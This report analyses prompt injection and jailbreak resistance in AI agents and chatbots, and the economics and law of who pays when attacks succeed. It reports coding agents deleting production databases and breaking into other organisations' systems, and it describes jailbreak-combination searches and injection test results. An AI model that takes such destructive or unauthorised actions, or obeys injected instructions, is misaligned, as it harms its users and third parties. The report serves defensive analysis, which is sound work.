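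The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting a real project would probably catch more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it says auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that neither problem is likely to reverse it. In August 2026, Anthropic, which has the best-documented injection protection, made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, so by default the agent now seldom asks permission.

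Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's rival product, Codex, in July 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts at each:

| Agent and mode | Who checks actions | Attack success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | Classifier | 0% |
| Claude Code, permissions bypassed (three models, average) | Nobody | 0.09% |
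| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | Automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | Nobody | 19.03% |

Codex was about three times as vulnerable in its more permissive mode. But the difference between the two products depended far more on the model than on the mode, and Claude with no checks was less vulnerable than Codex with its reviewer on. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, so neither company's browser protections were active. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the result.

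### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, fits the critics' claim much better. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can send email, manage files and run commands. In late January 2026, 25,000 people starred it in one day on GitHub, a site where developers share code, according to Admin By Request's *OpenClaw Went from Viral AI Agent to Security Crisis*.

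OpenClaw's security problems became public almost as quickly. On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of its control interfaces open to the internet, according to MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues methods of attack. Admin By Request reports more than 135,000 exposed installations by mid-February, many of them with no authentication. The company sells security software, and the two counts probably measure different things, so they are a poor guide to how fast the problem grew. Direct and indirect prompt injection were among the most common techniques in the incidents MITRE investigated.

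Many of the other problems were conventional. Tenable's *Agentic AI security* lists a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the user's machine with the user's privileges, two further command-injection flaws, and a few hundred malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public library of skills. An agent with fewer permissions would have had some of the same bugs, but attackers would have gained less from them.

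*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines how the two kinds of problem combine. The researchers searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues, then analysed the 162 posts and 180 issues that described relevant security problems. They found that familiar software weaknesses cause new kinds of failure when combined with an agent's memory, plug-ins, stored credentials and freedom to act. They also grouped 543 user suggestions for making OpenClaw safer into seven strategies, none of which they consider sufficient alone. People post about what went wrong, so the study cannot show how often ordinary users are harmed.

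OpenClaw therefore combined broad permissions with weak protection, but the permissions may not have caused the weakness. It was a young open-source project that became popular before anyone had built the kind of classifier that Anthropic spent months testing. Users also misconfigured their installations. Still, OpenClaw's rapid spread shows that many people will adopt an agent for what it can do without waiting for better protection.

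### FAR.AI's test of four chatbots

The best comparison for content is the AI Security Leaderboard, which the research non-profit FAR.AI launched in July 2026. It measures how well models resist jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It doesn't cover sexual content. It also doesn't test prompt injection, because FAR.AI sent every attack as an ordinary chat message and gave the models no agent tools.

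For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published research and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it in a fictional document. The others strengthen the attack, disguise its wording or follow up on the model's first answer. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possible ones, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

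Each combination then went through three rounds in each of five domains. To pass, it had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests, then on half of 24 others, and finally on 75% of the domain's full set of 72. Timm and colleagues call a combination that passes the last round a universal jailbreak, because an attacker can reuse it for almost any request in that domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
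|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The true counts may be higher. Automated graders decided which attacks had succeeded, and when people checked 600 responses, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a universal jailbreak shows that the safeguards failed, but the attacker may not have received working instructions.

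### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 is a simple average: what the team spent on attacking the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This can mislead, because ten successes may all be versions of one trick. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak would expect to pay:

cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × *N* × *R*

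Here *c* is the price of one attempt. The attacker first screens each combination on *K*₁ = 8 requests. A share *s* of the combinations pass, and the attacker tests those on 95 more requests, for a total of *K* = 103, which is enough to be fairly sure that the jailbreak is reliable. *N* is the number of combinations the attacker expects to go through before one succeeds, and *R* raises the cost when the successes are near-duplicates. If one combination in ten passes, screening cuts the average number of attempts per combination from 103 to 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5.

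By this stricter measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The exception is biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore too strong in claiming that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every domain. By the stricter measure, cyberattacks are also the most expensive of the four domains where random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok, although the announcement calls them Grok's weakest domain, at $24 by the simple average. Changing the assumptions changes the dollar amounts considerably but not the order of the models.

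The figure of about $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations would succeed, and the team converts that limit into a cost. Grok and Gemini have the same bound in biology, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any model. It also applies only to an attacker who tries random combinations with FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they expect to work better against the strongest models.

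### The proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI proposes the same set of attacks as a minimum standard for the industry. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably extract usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is meant only to identify weak protection, because a model that passes may still fall to a better attack. This is a sensible use of a static test, since a model that fails has weaknesses that other companies already know how to fix.

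To reach the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend filtering input and output, monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training the model not to let users override the developer's rules. FAR.AI concludes in its announcement that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is fair in the long run, since Anthropic and OpenAI already use such defences. But Timm and colleagues note that the strongest systems took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company that decides to catch up cannot do so immediately.

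Other testers agree about which models rank highest and lowest. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), from F5, a company that sells security products, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* suggests that settings account for some of the differences. When Cisco turned on reasoning in an earlier model, Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell by almost 45 percentage points.

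### Why permissiveness and weak protection can come apart

Grok's result fits the critics' claim, but Gemini's does not, because Google does not market Gemini as permissive and the model still failed FAR.AI's test by a wide margin. The results of injection tests fit the claim even less well. Grok 4 resisted injection about as well as the GPT models in the Arena, and on Anthropic's later test Meta's Muse Spark did better than every OpenAI model, despite Meta's record with companion chatbots. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern to Grok 4. It withstood every jailbreak FAR.AI tried, but injection attacks succeeded 20% of the time when attackers had 15 attempts.

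This is possible because the two kinds of attack require a model to detect different things. To resist a jailbreak, it has to detect that a request is for harmful content, however the user disguises it, whereas resisting an injection requires detecting that an instruction comes from someone with no authority to give it, even if the content is harmless. For example, rules about weapons or sex would not stop an injected instruction to mark an email as read.

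A developer that permits erotica allows more kinds of responses under its own rules, which rank highest in the instruction hierarchy, but it does not raise the rank of text on a web page. A model could therefore write almost anything its user asks for and still ignore every instruction it finds in an email.

Developers also build the two defences separately, because misuse classifiers and injection probes cannot replace each other. Training is just as specific to the kind of attack. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) credits the fall in injection success on GPT-5.6 to training against GPT-Red. A company can therefore defend against one kind of attack and neglect the other.

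A permissive policy is also different from weak enforcement. xAI allows sexual content that its competitors forbid, but Grok is not supposed to help with weapons. The experts who reviewed requests for Timm and colleagues disagreed most about how clearly harmful the chemical and explosives requests were, yet every model refused almost all of these when no jailbreak was attached. So Grok 4.5 scored poorly because jailbreaks got it to break rules it otherwise follows.

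Permissive features and weaker protection could still share a cause. A company that dislikes refusals may set all its filters loosely, or give its safety staff less money and time. xAI has also drawn criticism for releasing models without the safety documents that its rivals publish. A model trained to play provocative characters might be easier to manipulate through role-play, although no public experiment has isolated that effect. Grok 4, which had the good injection result, is about a year older than Grok 4.5, so its result may not apply to xAI's current products. The leaderboard covers only four developers, too few for a statistical test to settle whether permissive features go with weaker protection.

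Changes between two versions of Grok may reflect xAI's priorities. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. Either xAI strengthened protection against biological misuse specifically, or a broader change happened to help only there. If the improvement was deliberate, xAI was able to close the gap in biology but released Grok 4.5 with gaps in the other four domains.

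## Can buyers tell a protected product from an unprotected one, and who pays when an attack succeeds?

Most buyers cannot tell a protected product from an unprotected one, because vendors' published results are hard to compare and few customers run their own tests. When an attack succeeds, the user or the business that deployed the agent usually bears the loss, and the vendor rarely does. A vendor that pays for protection therefore gets only part of the benefit.

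### What vendors publish

In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers disclosed about prompt injection:

| Developer | What it tested | Attacks used | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8) | Tool use, coding, screen control and browser | Adaptive, by people and software | Separate rates for each surface, most with and without safeguards |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Connectors to outside apps | Known attacks | A score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model |
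| Google (Gemini 3) | No published injection test | None published | A claim of greater resistance, without a rate |
| Meta (Llama) | Its separate filters, on a public benchmark | The benchmark's own | Attack success with and without the filters |

OpenAI's failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, which looks like a small slip when reported as a success score. OpenAI did not describe the change as a regression, whereas Anthropic did disclose that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in coding. A buyer who compared OpenAI's 3.7% with Anthropic's 31.5% for an unprotected browser agent would probably still pick OpenAI. But OpenAI's figure comes from replaying known attacks and Anthropic's from professionals searching for new ones, so a vendor can look worse because it tests its product harder.

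OpenAI has published much more since then. In August it added injection results to its GPT-5.6 system card, including a failure rate of about 0.05% for Sol on direct attacks, as TechRepublic reports. In September it dropped the connectors test from its GPT-6 Astra card because recent models score too well on it. That is a sensible reason to retire a test, but buyers can no longer follow the one score OpenAI had been reporting.

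The Astra card also reports a more useful measure, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds. When Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its Arena on Astra, this was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports the same measure for a smaller set of Arena attacks, on which Sol scored 20.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0%. Because both companies tested Sol, we can roughly convert between the two sets. If Astra improved on Sol by the same proportion on Anthropic's set, its rate there would be about 6.3%, or about three times that of Opus 5. Astra also had safeguards switched on, while Anthropic tested Claude without them. OpenAI has therefore closed much of the gap with Anthropic, but probably not all of it. Astra's improvement over Sol on Gray Swan's attacks is also far smaller than the eighteenfold drop on OpenAI's internal test, partly because Gray Swan's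 figure counts 15 attempts instead of one.

Some results on prompt injection appear where a buyer might not look. In its alignment section, OpenAI describes a browsing test with a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. These are prompt injections, because they are text on a page that tries to redirect an agent. Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't show how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

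Most agents come with far less information. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 deployed agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no third-party testing for 23. Gray Swan's tracker provides some of the missing information, but it ranks models, and buyers mostly purchase whole products.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. The average quality of the remaining cars falls, so buyers offer even less, and in the extreme case only the bad cars, or lemons, remain on sale.

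Unlike car owners, AI vendors choose the quality of what they sell. Suppose protection costs a vendor $4 a month per customer and is worth $10 a month to each customer. If customers could see the protection, the vendor could raise its price by $7 and both sides would gain. If they can't see it, they will pay only for the chance that it is there. When a share *s* of vendors provide protection, customers will pay up to $10 × *s* extra for any product, protected or not. A vendor that drops its protection can charge the same price and save $4. Every vendor has this incentive, so *s* falls towards zero, and customers go without protection they would have paid for.

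Prompt injection fits this model unusually well. Customers never see the attacks that a safeguard prevented, and a well-made attack leaves no obvious sign that it succeeded, so customers learn little about how well a product is protected by using it.

The model fits less well where some customers can test. Let *m* be what the vendor earns from each customer before paying for protection, *c* the cost of protection, and *t* the share of customers who would discover that protection was missing and leave. Keeping the protection is more profitable if

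*m* − *c* > (1 − *t*) × *m*, which means *t* > *c*/*m*.

If a vendor earns $20 per customer and protection costs $4 per customer, protection pays for itself when customers who bring in a fifth of the revenue would leave without it. A careful minority can therefore secure protection for everyone, as long as the vendor sells them all the same product. Vendors often sell different versions, and Anthropic, for example, leaves some browser safeguards out of its API. A large customer can also insist on better terms or settings for itself without changing what small customers get.

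Vendors with good results can also publish them, and buyers can draw conclusions about vendors that don't. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested. OpenAI's move to a measure that Anthropic already used is encouraging, although OpenAI has not said that competition was the reason.

Akerlof's remedies included guarantees. A vendor that knows its product is well protected can cheaply promise to cover the losses from successful attacks, while a vendor with a weak product cannot afford the same promise. Buyers could therefore use the guarantee to judge a product's protection, which they can't assess for themselves. AI vendors' contracts mostly leave these losses with the buyer, as described below.

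### What buyers check

Around the end of 2025, VentureBeat surveyed 100 technical decision-makers and found that 34.7% of their organisations had bought and installed dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. The rest had not or could not say, and most of those had no clear plan to buy any. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 26% to 45%. The question covered only tools bought separately, so a company that relied on the protections built into a good product would count as undefended. The survey does not show why so few had bought such tools, and low demand may partly reflect doubt that they work.

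VentureBeat advises buyers to demand the attack success rate for the surface they will use, with and without safeguards, and written confirmation of which rate applies to their own installation. It says they should also demand evidence that the vendor used adaptive attackers and that outsiders tried to break the product, and should run their own tests before deployment. The survey did not measure how many buyers run such tests.

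Such tests are hard to do well. If a company tries 100 attacks and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident only that the success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 3%. To lower that limit to 0.5%, it would need to try about 600 well-designed attacks and see all of them fail. A dental practice that wants an assistant to read its email can't pay for that much testing, though a bank can.

Even banks have to take the protection they buy partly on trust. Constantin (2026) interviewed Mick McNeil, whose start-up sells banks a system for controlling AI agents, in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*. The system is designed on the assumption that some injections will get through, and it relies on limited permissions and human sign-off. When asked what had triggered a human approval or a stop in a live deployment, McNeil declined to discuss customers' operations.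 Confidentiality is a normal reason to decline, but it leaves the next customer with no record of how the product performs under real attack.

### Bug bounties and flaws out of scope

Independent researchers could supply some of the missing evidence, and bug bounties encourage them to look by paying for reports of flaws. Anthropic ran a one-week prompt injection bounty for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat found nothing similar in the other three developers' safety documents. The only bounty in OpenAI's documents concerned biological risks.

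Those documents don't cover every programme. OpenAI opened a wider safety bounty in March 2026 that accepts injections planted by third parties, but only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold keeps OpenAI from paying for flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works 5% of the time, even though an attacker who made 15 independent attempts with it would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Google's programme, as launched in October 2025, offers up to $20,000 for attacks that make a product take harmful actions in someone else's account. It excludes injections that only change what the model writes, such as an email that keeps a deadline out of a summary.

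Vendors also reject some reports. In 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that Gemini obeyed instructions written in invisible characters, for example in a calendar invitation. Google classed this as social engineering rather than a security flaw and took no action. In early 2026, LayerX showed that a calendar entry could lead Claude's desktop extensions to run an attacker's code. Anthropic declined to fix the problem. It said the attack fell outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand, because users install the extensions and grant the permissions themselves.

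Vendors have a reason to reject some reports of prompt injection, because paying for every rewording of an attack would be expensive and wouldn't fix the underlying weakness. But the user suffers the same harm whether or not the vendor counts the cause as a flaw, and buyers learn about a rejected report only if the researcher publishes it.

### Who bears the loss

A shopping agent that reads a hostile page may buy something its user never wanted. Banks tend to treat such a purchase as authorised because the user gave the agent the card, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. The article names American Express as the only card provider that currently protects customers against an agent's mistaken purchases. Its main source, Aaron Painter, has an interest in the problem because he runs an identity-verification company. The article deals mainly with mistakes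 and stolen accounts, and a victim of prompt injection could argue that the real instruction came from a criminal.

It could be difficult to prove that a prompt injection caused a purchase. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that many of these disputes will depend on who can prove what happened. Theft of credentials is easily recognised as fraud, but after an injection, the user's own agent places the order with genuine credentials, and the merchant ships an order that looks valid. The best evidence is the hostile page, which the attacker can delete, and the agent's log, which the vendor may hold.

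When an AI agent harms someone else, the business that deployed it is the natural defendant. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that US agency law treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a company can't blame the software as it might blame a disobedient employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a wrong answer its chatbot had given a customer. That was an ordinary error, but a customer who had tricked the chatbot, like the car buyer at the start of this report, would have a much weaker claim.

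Third parties, such as clients whose records a hijacked agent sends to a stranger, have signed nothing with the vendor, so its disclaimers don't bind them. They still need a legal ground to sue. US computer-crime statutes generally require intent, which neither the business nor the vendor had. A negligence claim requires showing that one of them failed to take reasonable care, which is hard to prove when no standard defines reasonable protection against injection. Product liability is a more promising route against vendors because a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), though that case concerned a chatbot and involved no attack.

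### What the contracts say

Customers can recover little of their own loss from the vendor. Reworked reports that every major provider of AI to businesses declines to guarantee the accuracy of its output, excludes liability for consequential losses and typically caps damages at the previous 12 months' fees. A firm that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000 under such a cap, even if an injection exposed its entire customer list. It might get nothing, because lost business usually counts as a consequential loss.

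Consumers are in a similar position. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms makes users responsible for all activity under their accounts. Loyal Agents, a project that proposes duties of loyalty and care for agents, surveyed four consumer products, including Claude and ChatGPT. It concluded that all four implicitly left the risk with the user and that paying for a better tier made no material difference.

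Some newer clauses cover agents specifically. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes terms in which the software company Docker disclaims liability for anything an agent does, "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". Docker's customers must also defend it against third-party claims. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes to vendors' terms, so it had reason to pick striking examples, but the difference between these two shows that vendors have some choice about how much liability they accept.

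Meta's new commercial terms, in force from 30 October 2026, make business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* adds that businesses using Meta's customer-service agents must cover Meta's legal costs if someone sues over what an agent did. The customer therefore pays for failures in a model that only Meta can inspect or retrain. Businesses can't negotiate these terms, and the only alternative is to stop using Meta's products commercially.

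Public criticism can lead a company to soften its contract terms. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a service for businesses with terms that lawyers read as a broad waiver of claims against the company. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI revised the terms within hours of the outlet's first enquiry and said it had not intended such a broad waiver. The new version still releases OpenAI from certain claims arising from a customer's own business agent, including claims about customer data, although one lawyer thought customers could sue for money.

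None of the quoted clauses mentions prompt injection, but most are broad enough to cover it. They weaken every vendor's incentive to prevent attacks. They do little to explain why some vendors prevent more attacks than others, because Anthropic and OpenAI disclaim liability in much the same way, yet their results on the same test in July 2026 differed by a factor of ten.

### Legal duties that could shift the loss

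Several new laws limit what vendors can disclaim or tell them what to build, but few were written with injection in mind:

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Partly: injury, damaged property and consumers' lost data |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Probably, for software that users install |
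| California AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | Indirectly: it removes one defence |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2026 and 1 January 2027 | Only if the result is catastrophic |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | A bill, announced on 1 October 2026 | Possibly, if a hijacked agent hacks someone |

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The new version expressly includes software, and a vendor cannot contract out of it. A criminal's involvement does not reduce what the vendor owes if a defect also contributed. These rules suit injection attacks well, but the directive compensates only individuals and only for certain kinds of damage. If a hijacked agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could claim, provided the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The owner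 could not claim if the agent emptied a bank account or leaked private email, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, which are the harms injection is most likely to cause.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products but does not compensate victims. Manufacturers must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also design products securely, supply security updates and release no product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, or risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The law covers AI browsers and coding agents that run on the user's computer, but it may not cover chatbots that people reach only through a website. Regulators are more likely to ask whether the vendor assessed the risk and took proportionate measures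 than to apply the ban on known vulnerabilities literally, which would rule out every agent that reads untrusted text. Their decisions could set the standard of reasonable protection that is now missing.

In the United States, California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new duty, so a victim still has to prove the rest of the case. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they are aimed at disasters. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so an attack that empties someone's mailbox would fall far below it.

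The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that overstate how secure their products are. Buyers cannot check these claims themselves, so without that power a seller could falsely advertise "enterprise-grade" protection without penalty. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Press reports describe the investigation as being about AI safety in general and do not establish that it covers prompt injection.

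In the most prominent lawsuits, a non-profit and Florida's attorney general have sued OpenAI after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. No outsider had hijacked those agents, so these cases also don't concern prompt injection. The Accountability Act responds to the same incidents. According to Dickinson Wright, it would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability for hacking. A court might apply it to an agent that an attacker had redirected, but most injections steal from or mislead the agent's own user rather than break into someone else's systems.

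### Insurance

Insurance could spread the remaining loss, but some policies are beginning to exclude AI while others explicitly cover it. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard wording for US insurers released an exclusion for harm caused by generative AI, for use in general liability policies. Major insurers have also sought approval to exclude AI from policies that cover professional mistakes and directors' decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI. However, a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

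An injection fits cyber insurance better than an agent's own mistake does, because an injection involves an attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used a valid access token to delete the production databases. There was no intruder, so a policy that requires one might not pay. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) notes that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is behind it. But after an injection, an insurer could still argue that the attacker never gained access and only sent an email, which an authorised agent obeyed.

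Businesses whose AI agents harm others are less likely to be covered by insurance. Stewarts explains that professional liability cover generally requires a wrongful act by the insured business, so a claimant would have to show that the business failed to take reasonable steps. Broad exclusions could also rule out cover whenever AI played any part in the loss, even if ordinary theft was the main cause.

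Insurers might also solve the lemons problem, because they can afford to test products and can base premiums on the results. Suppose a firm's agent meets 200 hostile messages a year and each successful attack costs $5,000. The expected annual loss is $5,000 at the Arena's lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and $85,000 at its highest, 8.5%. If premiums reflected this difference, the firm could use them to choose a product without reading a system card. Armilla, a specialist insurer, already tests AI models for vulnerabilities before covering them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

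The economics literature gives this hope mixed support. Insurance also makes customers less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm only when their monitoring and pricing outweigh that effect. He sees less scope for this in small losses and accidents involving a company's own products, where market forces already push sellers to take care. Prompt injection may be an exception to the extent that buyers can't see the protection they are paying for. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which promotes AI insurance, but he says it did not fund the research.

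Most insurers do not yet price the risk. An AIUC report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", meaning that conventional policies cover it without mentioning it (reported in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, 2026). Some in the industry call the warning overblown and a way to sell new policies. If the figure is roughly right, firms with well-protected agents mostly pay the same premium as firms with badly protected ones.

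Insurers also have reason to be wary of injection because it could cause losses for many policyholders at the same time. Thousands of businesses run agents on the same few models, and the Arena showed that an attack that beats the strongest model usually works on many of the others. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error. Some policies already exclude failures that affect many customers at once.

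## What do theory and evidence from elsewhere say about competition and safety?

Competition tends to improve safety when buyers want protection and can tell who provides it, and to weaken safety when they can't see a safeguard or would rather do without it. Theorists have mostly studied how rivals end up taking risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. There is less evidence than theory, and it consists mainly of one experiment with an imaginary AI race and some studies of other industries.

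### A game with two vendors

Suppose two vendors sell similar agents and each earns 50. Either can ship its next version early by leaving out injection protection. A vendor that ships early takes 20 from a slower rival, but attacks on its product then cause an expected loss of 30. The vendor bears a share *s* of that loss, and its customers and other people bear the rest. The numbers are invented for illustration. If both vendors ship early, neither takes anything from the other, so each vendor's earnings are:

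| | Rival waits | Rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor waits | 50 | 30 |
| Vendor ships early | 70 − 30*s* | 50 − 30*s* |

In both columns, shipping early changes the vendor's earnings by 20 − 30*s*, so it raises earnings whatever the rival does, as long as *s* is below two-thirds. Both vendors therefore ship early and earn 50 − 30*s* each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each vendor would earn more if both waited. If *s* is 0.2, for example, each earns 44 instead of 50.

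If *s* is zero, the vendors no longer have a dilemma. Both still ship early, but each earns 50, the same as it would have earned by waiting. Other people bear the whole loss of 60. Vendors whose contracts pass nearly all losses to customers therefore have little reason to want an agreement to slow down.

In this game, a vendor without a rival would gain nothing by hurrying, and would wait if it bore any of the loss. Real monopolists sometimes hurry too, to earn revenue sooner or save the cost of protection. But each vendor can take the 20 from the other only because they compete.

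Competition can also strengthen safeguards. If some buyers notice that protection is missing and refuse to buy, the vendor loses *d* in sales. Waiting is then more profitable when 30*s* + *d* exceeds 20. If *s* is 0.2, *d* has to be more than 14. But *d* will be small if buyers can't tell a protected product from an unprotected one.

Dissatisfied buyers may leave only when they have a protected product to switch to, in which case a vendor that ships early loses none of them if its rival ships early too. With *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 16, a vendor whose rival waits earns 50 by waiting and 48 by shipping early. If the rival ships early, the vendor earns 30 by waiting and 44 by also shipping early. It is now stable for both vendors to wait or for both to ship early, and each vendor will do what it expects the other to do.

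### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *q*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise ends in disaster.

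A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* determines how much skill matters. When *μ* is high, a weak team can't gain much by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *q*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *qe* to it, the difference between *q* and *q*(1 − *e*). In return, it accepts an extra risk *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway.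 The gain and the cost balance when

*qe*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *q* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, when they dislike losing to them more, and when skill matters less.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

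| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has neither of these reasons to take risks.

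There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race is safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

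This result is not a reason to withhold attack success rates. In the model, the danger comes from knowledge about how capable the teams are. With published attack success rates, buyers can see how well a product is protected, which raises *d* in the vendors' game.

### Shared disasters and rivals who watch each other

This model gives every team a payoff of 0 if a disaster occurs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this amounts to assuming the disaster harms all teams equally. Working from the same assumption, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rivals may race however large the potential catastrophe is. A company that stays out of the race still suffers if a competitor causes the catastrophe, so holding back protects it only from its own mistakes.

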